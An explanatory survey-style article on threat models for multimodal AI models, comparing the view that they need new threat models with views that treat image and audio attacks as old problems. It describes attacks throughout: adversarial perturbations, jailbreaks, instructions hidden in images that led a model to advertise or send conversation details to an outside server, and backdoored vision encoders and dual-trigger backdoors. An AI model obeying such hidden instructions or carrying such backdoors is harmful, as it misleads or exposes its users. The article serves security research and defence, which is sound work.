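# Threat models for multimodal AI: what an attacker must know, how attacks cross between media, and whether internal stages can be attacked

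## Threat models and how multimodal models are built

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in two or more kinds of input, called modalities, such as text, images, audio or video, and answers from their combination. Most have a language model at their core, so they usually answer in text whatever the input. People use them to read scanned paperwork, summarise long videos and operate computers from screenshots, and in all of these uses some of the input may come from strangers.

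A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know about it, what they can change and what counts as success. A claim that a system is secure has no clear meaning without one, because a model that resists people who can only use it through a web browser may fail at once against someone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. Researchers developed most existing threat models for systems with a single modality. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that multimodal models need different ones, because knowledge or control of one modality can be enough for an attack, an attack can enter through one modality and take effect in another, and the internal stages that combine modalities can also be attacked.

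### What a threat model contains

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens (training or deployment), and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Security engineers already knew most of the goals from other software. An attacker may want to cause wrong output (an integrity violation), slow or stop the service (availability), or obtain private data or details of the model itself (privacy). Generative models add misuse, where the attacker wants output that the owner's restrictions forbid.

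An attacker's capabilities are the parts of a system they can control or access. One attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code, or the inputs it receives once in use. Another may only be able to send queries and read the answers. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add resource control, which means control of outside material that the model will take in, such as a file or web page. Someone who writes a document that another person uploads has this capability, even without an account on the system.

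Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and relies on sending queries and observing the answers. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against a worst-case attacker. A successful white-box attack therefore does not show that an attacker with less access would succeed.

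An attacker's knowledge and capability are separate, though easy to confuse. A researcher may know every parameter of an openly released model but be able to change only one photograph that it receives. A contractor who labels training images may control thousands of examples without knowing anything about the architecture.

Grey-box access fits multimodal models especially well because developers often assemble them from parts with different origins. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) mention an attacker who holds the image-processing part while the language model stays secret. Yet of the 65 studies whose set-ups they tabulate, they class 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box, 9 as mixed and only 4 as grey-box. The low grey-box count is partly a matter of labelling. An attacker who builds an image against a public component and then tries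 it on a closed assistant has white-box access to the component and black-box access to the assistant. Jain and colleagues list one 2023 study, by Zhao and colleagues, under both grey-box and black-box. Because a single label is too coarse for such systems, a threat model should specify the attacker's access to each part.

### One photograph and one question

Take an assistant that reads documents. A user photographs an invoice from a supplier, uploads the picture and types a question: what is the total, and when is it due? Jain and colleagues write what happens next in three steps:

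$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z = f(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z)$$

Here $X_1$ is the photograph, $X_2$ is the typed question and $n$ is 2. An encoder $E_i$ turns each input into vectors, which are lists of numbers that later stages can use. The fusion stage, $f$, combines the vectors from different modalities. The last stage, $g$, generates the answer $Y$.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* by Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model-building team, describes actual components that the symbols can stand for. The image encoder is SigLIP-2, a network of about 400 million parameters in the default version. It cuts the picture into small square patches and produces vectors that describe them. For example, with patches 14 pixels wide, a picture of 448 by 448 pixels yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 vectors. The language model can't use these vectors directly, because the two networks were trained separately and work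 with vectors of different lengths. A connector, which Qwen calls a "merger", converts them. This small two-layer network turns each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring vectors into one vector of the length that the language model uses, so 1,024 vectors become 256.

The language model splits the typed question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table it learned in training. The vectors from the invoice and the question then form one sequence. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which describes the previous model in the series, the image vectors enter the language model's context in the same way as any other token's vector. The pixels go no further than the encoder, so if something has made $Z_1$ misrepresent the total on the invoice, the language model cannot check the photograph to correct it.

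In this design, no separate part performs $f$. The language model is a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position in the sequence draw on the positions before it. The question and the invoice mix in these layers, which also produce the answer one token at a time, so one network performs both $f$ and $g$. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable marker, the "fusion boundary", which is the first layer in which vision and text tokens can interact. The boundary is slightly less clear in Qwen3-VL, which takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes them through their own connectors and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. Image information therefore keeps arriving after fusion has begun.

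Other models do have a recognisable fusion component. *Rethinking the Safety Landscape for Foundation Models*, an earlier workshop paper by Li, Zhao and colleagues, describes cross-attention layers as performing fusion by letting one modality's vectors use information from another's. When somebody reports an attack "on the fusion stage", it is worth checking which of these arrangements the target had.

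### Joined models and natively trained models

Qwen3-VL is a joined model, meaning its developers took a ready-made image encoder and a language model and trained them to work together. Most vision-language models are built this way, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). *More Than Seeing* (2026) contrasts this with native training, in which a single model learns from mixed text and images from the start, so the modalities share parameters throughout and don't need to be joined later. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a growing shift towards introducing images early in training and names Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as examples.

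"Native" describes how a model was trained, not which parts it has. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains that Qwen3.5 learned natively from interleaved text, images and video but still has a vision encoder. Kimi K3 also has an encoder, which its developers trained from scratch together with the rest of the model. Some other recent models have no encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the language model.

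Brown and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, tested what the encoder contributes. They trained every version from scratch on the same data, with the same total computation, and compared how well each answered questions about images. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as one pretrained separately. Models without an encoder did worse, especially at reading text and charts, and enlarging the language model by 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the encoder, did not close the gap. Vision-only modules inside the language model's early layers did about as well as a separate encoder. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that adding an encoder brings no inherent advantage when everything is trained from scratch. Brown and colleagues suspect that the earlier team trained its encoder with too low a learning rate.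 They also object that it judged the models by an average over several kinds of data, which hid the visual deficit. Their own test, on questions about images, is closer to what a document reader has to do. If they are right, document-reading assistants will still have parameters that serve only vision, but developers will have less reason to take them from a public source.

How the encoder was trained affects what an attacker can know. In the simplest joined models, such as LLaVA, the encoder stays frozen while the connector is trained (*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, 2026). If that encoder is public, anyone can download an exact copy of part of the product. Qwen started from the public SigLIP-2 weights and trained them further, so an attacker facing a closed product built the same way could get the encoder's starting weights but not its final ones. If an encoder was trained from scratch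 as part of the model, no related version is public unless the developer releases one. Experiments are needed to show whether models without a separate encoder are safer as a result.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

The literature uses the word "alignment" for two unrelated things, often in the same paper.

Modality alignment is training that gives similar vectors to matching content in different modalities, such as a photograph of an invoice and the words "an invoice". Contrastive training, the method behind the widely used CLIP encoders, does this directly by rewarding similarity between an image and its own caption. Connector training does it more loosely. Qwen's first stage, called "Vision-Language Alignment", trains only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of image captions, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. In simple joined models, the training signal comes only from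 predicting text, so an image vector need not resemble any word's vector as long as the language model can use it.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Many authors also call it "alignment" or "safety alignment". *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), for example, describes "aligning" the older Qwen-VL's responses with user expectations in a stage devoted to instruction following and safety.

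Li and colleagues use "targeted misalignment" for an input whose vectors an attacker has moved close to those of unrelated or harmful content. Because of the overlap, a reader from AI safety might think the term means a model with bad goals. Success at one kind of training also implies nothing about the other. A connector trained on captions and scanned text may pass a harmful request from a photograph to the language model intact, but whether the model refuses depends on its safety training.

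### The attacks and how researchers count them

A perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the model's answer. In the notation above the attacker replaces $X_i$ with $X_i + \delta_i$ and keeps the change within a budget:

$$\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i$$

The norm on the left measures the size of the change. With $p = \infty$ the budget caps the change to any single pixel, with $p = 2$ it caps the overall size of the change, and with $p = 0$ it caps the number of pixels changed. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for any $\delta$ that makes the answer wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for a $\delta$ that produces a chosen answer. The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. For example, a line of small print at the foot of the invoice turns white pixels black, which exceeds any tight cap on single pixels, but the user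 may still never read it. The bound makes less sense for text, since words do not change by small amounts.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training forbids. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model was only meant to read, such as a sentence addressed to the assistant on an invoice. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection more broadly, as any attack that exploits the combination of untrusted input with a trusted party's prompt, and call the hidden kind "indirect". Users usually carry out jailbreaks themselves, but they are usually the victims of hidden instructions.

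Poisoning is interference with training, most often by inserting or altering training examples. It can be used to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular logo on the page, while the model otherwise performs normally. The attacker usually needs control over both some of the training data and an input that carries the trigger. Anyone who can publish a PDF online has some chance of getting it into training data collected from the web. Qwen, for example, drew 3 million PDFs for document training from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

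An attacker without access to the target can build an attack on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect, and hope that it also works on the target. An attack that does so is said to transfer. This happens often enough that researchers have studied why. Demontis and colleagues, as summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, found that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the surrogate is.

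The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion. Suppose an attacker alters 100 invoices, and the assistant then gets 60 totals wrong but reports the figure the attacker wanted in only 5. Two papers could report this same experiment as a 60 per cent or a 5 per cent success rate, depending on whether they count any wrong total or only the attacker's figure.

### The single-modality baseline

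With one modality, the pipeline reduces to $Y = g(E(X))$. It has no fusion step, and an attacker can tamper with only one input.

Li and colleagues summarise the threat models for such systems. An attacker targeting an image classifier changes the image at the time of use, within a norm bound and without access to the training data, and succeeds if the model mislabels it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box versions of this attack typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which makes them practical. A poisoning attacker can add to the training set and aims either to worsen overall performance or to plant a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. An attacker trying to jailbreak a text-only language model writes a prompt and succeeds if the model produces forbidden output. White-box jailbreakers compute strings of text to attach to the request, grey-box ones use the model's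 token scores or a little retraining, and black-box ones rely on techniques such as role-play. The defender generally has full access to the model and sometimes a small set of clean data. Careful evaluations also assume that the attacker knows the defence, because Tramèr and colleagues got round 13 published defences by designing attacks for each.

These threat models come from research papers, and attackers outside the laboratory may use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the team found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. The sample excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, so it may miss subtler attacks, but it suggests that norm-bounded perturbations poorly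 represent what typical attackers do.

The baseline is also broader than the image classifier used in many comparisons. Vassilev and colleagues state that their classification of attacks on predictive systems does not depend on the modality of the data, and their treatment of generative systems already includes instructions hidden in material that a language model retrieves. Attackers who control only part of the input, and users who are the victims, were therefore familiar from text-only systems. Comparing the photographed invoice with the same invoice pasted in as text shows more about what images add than comparing either with a classifier.

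## The view that multimodal models need a new threat model

In a short 2025 paper at a workshop of ICCV, a computer-vision conference, Li, Zhao and their co-authors called on researchers to rethink which attackers they assume and what defenders can take for granted. They made the case again in a survey, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and posted online that August, which keeps the same outline and adds a table of 30 studies. Li, Li and Ye, in *Towards Safe Multi-Modal Learning*, a 2026 conference tutorial, describe safety challenges that "differ fundamentally" from those of learning with a single modality.

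Li and colleagues base the argument on how multimodal models are built. They think an encoder brings in the weaknesses of its own kind of data, alignment can match modalities wrongly, and fusion can produce a harmful combination of two inputs that looked harmless apart. They object that the seven earlier surveys they compare with their own mostly sort attacks by phase (training or use) or by input (image or text). An attack that depends on the relation between an image and a text has no obvious place in such a scheme.

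### Three changes to the threat model

*Relaxed capability* means that an attacker can compromise the whole model with access to only part of it. The usual example is an image that is built using only the image encoder but misleads the language model connected to it. A *cross-modality threat* exploits the interaction between modalities. An altered image may get the language model to produce forbidden text, or a malicious prompt may change how the model reads a picture. *Expanded attack surface* refers to the claim that attackers can target modality alignment and fusion as well as the model's inputs and outputs.

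A dishonest supplier could illustrate all three. The supplier controls the invoice but not the user's question, which is relaxed capability. Changes to the photograph alter the text that the assistant writes, which is a cross-modality threat. The changes may work by giving the photograph the vectors of a different document, in which case the error arises inside the model and nobody inspecting the photograph or the question would see it.

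The statement in both papers that attackers "no longer need full-system access" is too strong. It implies that attackers once needed it, yet Li and colleagues' own review of single-modality attacks includes attackers who only send queries. The new element, if there is one, is that a multimodal system has separable parts and an attacker may have full access to one of them.

### Three classes of threat

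Li and colleagues also sort threats by where the trouble arises.

In *compromised modality integration*, an attacker manipulates one or more modalities and the error spreads as the model combines them. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, planted a backdoor in the kind of image encoder that developers share and reuse. Any picture with a faint trigger then produced nearly the same vectors as an image the attacker had chosen. The attacker has the original encoder and a collection of images, but knows nothing about the assistants later built on the encoder. Given a picture with the trigger, those assistants describe the attacker's image instead, and repeat the error when asked follow-up questions. Liu and Zhang report a success rate above 99 per cent and a relative error of 77.6 per cent in visual understanding across eight benchmarks.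 The danger is greatest where developers adopt a shared encoder and leave it frozen.

*Modality misalignment* concerns vectors that match when they should not, or fail to match when they should. Researchers usually measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, made small changes to images and sounds in order to raise

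$$\cos\big(E_1(X_1+\delta_1),\; E_2(T)\big)$$

where $T$ is any content the attacker picks from another modality. A person sees or hears almost no difference, but every program that relies on the vectors treats the altered input as if it meant $T$. The attacker need not know which programs those are. On two openly available encoders, the altered inputs passed for the attacker's target more than 99 per cent of the time in tests without task-specific training. On Titan, a closed Amazon product, the figure for images was 42 per cent.

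*Fused safety risks* come from inputs that seem harmless separately but do harm together. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) trained models to give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice only when the picture and the question both carried a trigger. After poisoning 1 per cent of the training data, they got that answer on more than 98 per cent of inputs with both triggers. Requiring both triggers makes the backdoor harder to discover, because a user is much less likely to set off two by accident than one. The victim gets the finished model from the attacker, which gives the attacker far more control than access to a single modality would.

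The classes overlap, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the workshop paper. They discuss the same jailbreak, which pairs an image with an innocent-looking question, under both compromised integration and fused risks. The classes also include failures that involve no attacker. For example, a low-resolution photograph may lose a digit, and the model may confidently guess the missing digit. Li and colleagues list such hallucinations among the threats, though they grant in the workshop paper that hallucination has no formal threat model.

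### Knowing one modality or controlling one

The definition of relaxed capability changed between the two papers, from what an attacker must know to what an attacker must control. In 2025 Li and colleagues wrote that "knowledge of just one modality" can be enough to compromise the entire model. In 2026 Li and colleagues wrote that "compromising a subset of modalities can suffice".

Suppose a company builds its invoice reader from a public image encoder and a secret language model. If an attacker needs to know only one modality, keeping the language model secret does little to protect the company. If an attacker needs to control only one modality but must know more than one, secrecy may still work, but an honest user typing an honest question does not make the system safe.

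Li and colleagues do not comment on the change, and the studies they mark for relaxed capability include both kinds. *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, 2024) used access to the image encoder alone to build images that mislead several models sharing that encoder. This fits the 2025 wording, as does Liu and Zhang's backdoor. In two other studies, the attacker controls one input but has full knowledge of the model. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) altered only the image but computed the alteration through the entire model, and the attack's success rate fell to almost zero on models with a very different architecture. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) made images that provoke answers about eight times the usual length, to waste the operator's computing power. Its main threat model assumes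 full knowledge of the target's architecture and parameters, although the study also tested targets that the attacker could not inspect.

The idea of "compromising" a modality is also vague about what the attacker changes. Luo and colleagues' attacker alters a picture, whereas Liu and Zhang's tampers with the encoder that processes every picture. A company can guard against a tampered encoder by checking where it came from, but that check doesn't protect against an altered picture.

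### What the survey's table counts

Li and colleagues mark 23 of the 30 studies in the survey's table for at least one of the three changes, but only two for all three. The other seven studies concern hallucination and have no marks. The marks for each class are as follows.

| Class of threat | Attack studies | Relaxed capability | Expanded attack surface | Cross-modality threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
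| Compromised modality integration | 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Modality misalignment | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Fused safety risks | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 10 | 16 | 6 |

The totals are less informative than they look, because a study's class nearly determines its marks. Every attack under compromised integration has the mark for relaxed capability, and every attack under misalignment or fusion has the mark for an expanded attack surface. The figure of 16 therefore mostly reflects how many studies Li and colleagues filed under misalignment and fusion, and is not separate evidence that attackers can reach those stages.

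It is odd that the survey marks no misalignment study as a cross-modality threat. Li and colleagues define such threats as ones that "exploit interactions across modalities", and Zhang and colleagues call their own attack cross-modal. The survey also doesn't mark the backdoor of Walmer and colleagues, which needs a trigger in each of two modalities. By the survey's own definition, its count of six is probably too low.

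### Causes that different attacks share

Jain and colleagues also give the view some support. They sort attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be wrong answers, forbidden output, control over what the model does, or lasting damage through training. They argue that attacks with different goals often work because they exploit the same weakness in how the modalities are joined.

The weakness of this kind that Jain and colleagues name most often is "misalignment and integration failures". The model cannot reliably match two inputs, or cannot reconcile them when they conflict, sometimes because it relies too heavily on one modality. Jain and colleagues trace three kinds of attack to this weakness: those that produce wrong answers, jailbreaks, and those that take control of the model's behaviour. They also find that weaknesses in the shared vector space cause both wrong answers and jailbreaks.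 If they are right, a developer who gives each of these problems to a different team may have all the teams fixing the same fault, which would be a good reason to include modality alignment and fusion in a threat model.

The evidence is weaker than the argument, however. Jain and colleagues assign causes by interpreting published attacks. They don't test these causes by fixing one weakness and recording which attacks stop working. For one jailbreak, the only cause they list is "jailbreaking and safety bypass", which restates the result. Their table for poisoning and backdoors lists causes such as training data and weaknesses inherited from ready-made components, but not integration failures. Inherited weaknesses do fit relaxed capability, since an attacker may be able to study a component before anyone builds a product around it. But Jain and colleagues attribute attacks that use hidden instructions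 to models' tendency to follow instructions rather than to any particular modality, and text-only models have that tendency too.

### What defenders can assume

Li and colleagues conclude that defenders can no longer assume they know which modality an attacker has compromised or what type of attack to expect. A developer who screens only text may miss a harmful request inside an image, and one who defends only against altered images is still exposed to attacks through text. This conclusion follows more directly from the claim about control than from the claim about knowledge, and it applies best where any input might be hostile. The operator of an invoice reader often knows more about where an attack could come from, because the pictures come from suppliers and the questions come from the operator's own users.

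They also warn against giving each modality a separate defence, because this can disturb the cross-modal relations the model needs. For example, a filter that smooths photographs to remove perturbations might also blur the small print the user is asking about.

The last requirement Li and colleagues set concerns access to the model's internals. If damage can occur during modality alignment or fusion, someone who sees only the inputs and outputs may miss it. In 2025 they wrote that defences "may need access" to the vectors inside the model. In 2026 they wrote that safety measures "should intervene at internal stages". A company that rents a model through an interface usually can't intervene there, so under the stronger wording, much of the work would fall to whoever runs the model.

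Li and colleagues do see one advantage in having several modalities. Different inputs often carry overlapping information, so a model could check one against another and give less weight to whichever looks corrupted. This might help with a video whose soundtrack contradicts its pictures, but it would not help with the invoice, because the user who asks for the total has not supplied a second copy to check against.

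### The facts on which the view depends

The way developers build these models makes the three changes plausible, but it does not show how large they are. That depends on several questions of fact:

1. How often does an attack built against one component work on a complete model whose other parts the attacker cannot inspect? If it rarely does, the 2025 version of relaxed capability fails, even if the 2026 version holds.
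2. Does a model that refuses a written request also refuse it as a picture or a recording? If safety training carries over well, many cross-modality jailbreaks become ordinary jailbreaks in another format.
3. Can an attacker put anything directly into modality alignment or fusion? Li and colleagues call these stages "entry points", but Zhang and colleagues' attack enters as an image or a sound, and Walmer and colleagues' attack enters through training.
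4. Do current models face harmful combinations whose parts would each pass a competent check? A backdoor that someone deliberately trained into a model shows that such combinations are possible, but not that they arise in models trained honestly.
5. Do the attacks work on deployed products, where operators add filters and may know which inputs come from strangers?

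## Two views that doubt the need for a new threat model

Many security specialists accept that people can attack models through images and sound but doubt that this calls for a new kind of threat model. Some think these attacks exploit a weakness that text-only language models already had. Others object to how researchers imagine attackers, and a framework with more components and stages gives researchers more room to imagine them.

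### New channels for an old problem

The argument starts from an attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type a command where a name belongs, and the database will run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value. The programmer Simon Willison had this attack in mind when he coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, and he wrote that he knew how to beat the database version but not the new one. A language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one sequence of tokens. Training can make it favour the developer's instructions, but nothing outside the model's learned behaviour enforces the distinction.

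In October 2023, weeks after OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users upload images, Willison's blog post *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* collected early attacks. In one, text almost the same colour as its background made the model advertise a shop's sale. In another, text in a cartoon led the model to send details of the conversation to an outside server. The attackers didn't have to compute anything to make these images, and needed to know only that the model could read. Willison gave the same explanation he had given for text attacks, that language models are gullible and must stay so to be useful, because people want them to follow instructions.

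OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, now supports this view. Its new Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in August, again ranks prompt injection first, as LLM01:2026. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing, the entry treats images and audio tracks as "delivery surfaces", along with retrieved documents, tool output and a model's stored memory. The input need not come from the user or be visible or readable to people. OWASP added attacks that hide instructions in images or audio to this entry instead of creating a new one, reasoning that thin new categories would fragment the list for no gain. Eric (2026), a developer who blogs on a Taiwanese site, notes in *第二週回顧* ("Second-week review") that the entry also sorts attacks by how they arrive, how they spread and how the attacker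 encodes them. Images belong to the first of these groupings, as a way of delivering an attack.

Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, made a similar point at a conference in June 2026. He said that models have no reliable way to enforce different privileges for system prompts, user queries and retrieved content, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, had set a practical rule that instructions found in images, attached files or tool output carry no authority by default.

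The best argument for this view is that a threat model organised by who supplied the content doesn't need revising whenever developers add a format, as one organised by format does. Companies can also act on it. The OWASP document, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone does fool it. An invoice reader that can report a total but cannot change a supplier's bank details is safer whether the supplier's hidden sentence arrives as text, pixels or speech.

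If the channel makes no difference, the same hidden instruction should work about equally well in text and in an image, provided the model can read both. Eric (2026) made this comparison in a small test, reported in *多模態注入* ("Multimodal injection"). He gave the model Gemma 4 an event poster and a separate note containing a made-up secret. He put the same hostile instruction in the note, in clear writing on the poster or in faint writing on the poster, or left it out. The model repeated a public code from the poster in all 20 runs, so it was receiving the images, but it did not obey the instruction in any format.

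Eric rightly declines to rank the channels on this evidence. Each version had only five runs, and an attack that worked 45 per cent of the time would fail all five about one time in 20, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. He also points out that the model could have read the code at the top of the poster without reading the faint writing below it. A useful comparison would need an instruction that sometimes succeeds as text, because otherwise no format can do worse.

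### Attacks that contain no instruction

Li and colleagues could reply that many of the attacks they survey contain no instruction. A supplier can alter a photograph so that the assistant misreads the total, without putting any instruction on the page. Zhang and colleagues alter images and sounds so that they take on the vectors of other content. Gao and colleagues use images that cause the model to give very long answers. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still be vulnerable to all three attacks.

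OWASP's own documents are compatible with this reply. OWASP's *Input threats*, a page on a companion site, lists evasion (getting a model to make a wrong decision) separately from prompt injection. The 2026 list also has an entry for weaknesses in vectors. According to Respan, these attacks exploit the geometry of the vector space and the way similarity search works, and many succeed with content that contains no instructions. That entry mainly concerns systems that search stored documents, so it only partly fits an altered photograph. In the previous edition of the prompt-injection entry, from late 2024, OWASP was closer to Li and colleagues' position, warning that multimodal models might face new cross-modal attacks and would need defences of their own.

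A broader version of the channel view holds that what matters is whether content comes from a trusted source, whatever the attacker does with it. This covers the misread total fairly well, because the company should treat any figure on the invoice as the supplier's claim, and a dishonest supplier could have printed a false total anyway. But everyone who reads the invoice sees a printed false total, whereas an altered photograph can make the assistant read a different figure from the one the accountant sees. This weakens the safeguard of having a person glance at the picture before approving payment. Text allows some similar tricks, such as using letters that look alike, but a photograph gives the attacker millions of pixel values to adjust.

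The broader version fits Liu and Zhang's backdoor less well, because the faulty part is the image encoder, which the company chose and trusts. OWASP covers tampered components in its entries on supply chains and poisoning. An opponent of new threat models can therefore fairly argue that the existing list covers most of these attacks, though not all under prompt injection. However, the list has no entry that treats the relation between two inputs as a danger in itself.

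A more practical reply is that even if trust is the right basis for the boundary, modality affects how well a developer can enforce it. With text, software can usually record which characters the user typed and which came from a web page. A screenshot may show the user's own notes beside a stranger's advertisement, and a microphone may pick up both the user and a television. The sources arrive in one file, and someone has to separate them before assigning trust. OpenAI's default avoids this problem by denying authority to everything in an image, though that inconveniences a user who photographs a handwritten to-do list. A voice assistant cannot adopt the same rule for sound, because its users give instructions by speaking.

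Jailbreaks raise another problem, because the attacker is typically the user, and a boundary between the user and strangers then gives no protection. Protection depends instead on whether the model refuses a harmful request that arrives as a picture or a recording. Someone who holds the channel view could compare such a request to one in a rare language that safety training neglected, and expect more training to fix the problem. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the argument about instructions and data.

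### Attackers nobody has met

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised a large literature on defending image classifiers against small perturbations. Papers in that literature often presented the work as security research, with examples about self-driving cars and stop signs. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a real attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. The attacker doesn't have to start from a particular photograph and change each pixel by an amount too small to see.

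To make the point systematic, they sorted attackers by how freely they can choose the input:

- An attacker making an *indistinguishable perturbation* must alter a given input so slightly that a person comparing it with the original would notice nothing.
- An attacker making a *content-preserving perturbation* may change a given input noticeably but must keep its content, as when someone uploads a pirated film that people still want to watch.
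- An attacker limited to *non-suspicious input* can submit anything that would not alarm a person who sees or hears it.
- An attacker limited to *content-constrained input* can submit anything that still does a particular job, as a spam email must still advertise something.
- An attacker with *unconstrained input* can submit anything, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

They found no compelling example of a real attacker who had to make indistinguishable perturbations, although most of the defence papers assumed such an attacker.

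They also described what they called the test set attack, in which the attacker makes no alteration and simply tries ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Suppose an invoice reader misreads 2 per cent of ordinary photographs and the errors are independent. A supplier who can test 100 photographs in advance will find at least one misreading with probability

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87$$

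Defending the assistant against tiny perturbations would not lower this figure unless it also lowered the ordinary error rate.

The criticism applies to multimodal research that carried over the small-perturbation budget. Zhang, Gao and Luo and their colleagues all kept their alterations hard to see. But the supplier in the invoice example writes the entire document, and nobody has an untouched copy to compare it with, so realistically the page only has to avoid looking suspicious, and small print meets that requirement. The criticism has little force against the attacks in Willison's post, which put words in a picture. It is also weaker where an attacker must disguise existing material, such as a banned photograph that must get past an automated filter and remain recognisable. Even then, the attacker may change the picture visibly, so the usual budget is stricter than necessary.

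*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence from industry. A gradient shows how to change each pixel to have the most effect on a model's output, and computing one exactly requires the model's parameters. The paper includes the case study that supplied the phishing pages with cropped, masked and blurred images described earlier. It also reviews recent research on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences. Its two main recommendations about threat models are that researchers describe the attacker's relation to the whole system, because a deployed model usually sits behind other checks, and that they consider what an attack costs the attacker and the defender.

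Gao and colleagues' attack, which wastes the operator's computing power, shows what a cost-based assessment would change. Its main version requires full knowledge of the model, but an attacker with an ordinary account could try to run up the same bill by sending many expensive requests. OWASP moved its entry on runaway computing costs from tenth to sixth place in 2026, and Invicti says that multimodal requests can raise the cost of a single malicious input. The danger to operators is real, but they can set a spending limit without knowing whether the attacker computed a gradient.

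How often an attacker can realistically have full knowledge of a model depends on the product. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, a survey for practitioners, Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) say that typically only internal teams know a model completely, but that openly released models are particularly exposed. Many companies build on open models, and if a product uses a public image encoder, an attacker can compute exact gradients for that part of it. Most multimodal research does not assume full knowledge, as Jain and colleagues' count of black-box studies shows.

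Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, make an argument that partly conflicts with that of Gilmer and colleagues. They argue that robustness to small perturbations was a toy problem, but researchers could state it exactly and check whether a defence worked, and after a decade they still had not solved it. Work on language models has moved to problems that are closer to real use but much vaguer. An attacker may write anything, success depends on someone's judgment of whether an answer is harmful, and a company can change a closed model before anyone repeats the experiment. Rando and colleagues recommend separating work that shows a real system has a flaw, which may take only one crude example, from work that studies well-defined problems to understand how models fail.

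Multimodal research often mixes the two. A paper may set an exact limit on pixel changes but then ask another language model to judge whether the answer was harmful, which makes the success rate debatable. Li and colleagues' category of fused risks is especially open to this criticism, because a study of it must first establish that each input was harmless separately, and that depends on who checks and how carefully. However, pixel values, unlike words, vary almost continuously, so gradient methods work well on them, and a failed attack on an image is usually more informative than a failed automated search for words. Small perturbations are therefore useful for studying a model's weaknesses even if real attackers never use them.

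### How much the absence of attackers proves

OWASP's 2026 ranking illustrates how hard it is to tell which attackers exist. For the first time, the project checked its members' votes against recorded incidents. It collected 7,714 incidents, found enough detail to classify 6,639, and gave the incident data a quarter of the weight in the ranking. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach public databases.

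That could be true, but the count would be the same if few people tried, or if victims never noticed. Records of blocked attempts would help distinguish these explanations. The figure should also trouble anyone who combines the two doubting views. Hiding text in an image is the kind of easy attack that Apruzzese and colleagues would expect criminals to prefer, so difficult mathematics can't explain why it is rare in public records.

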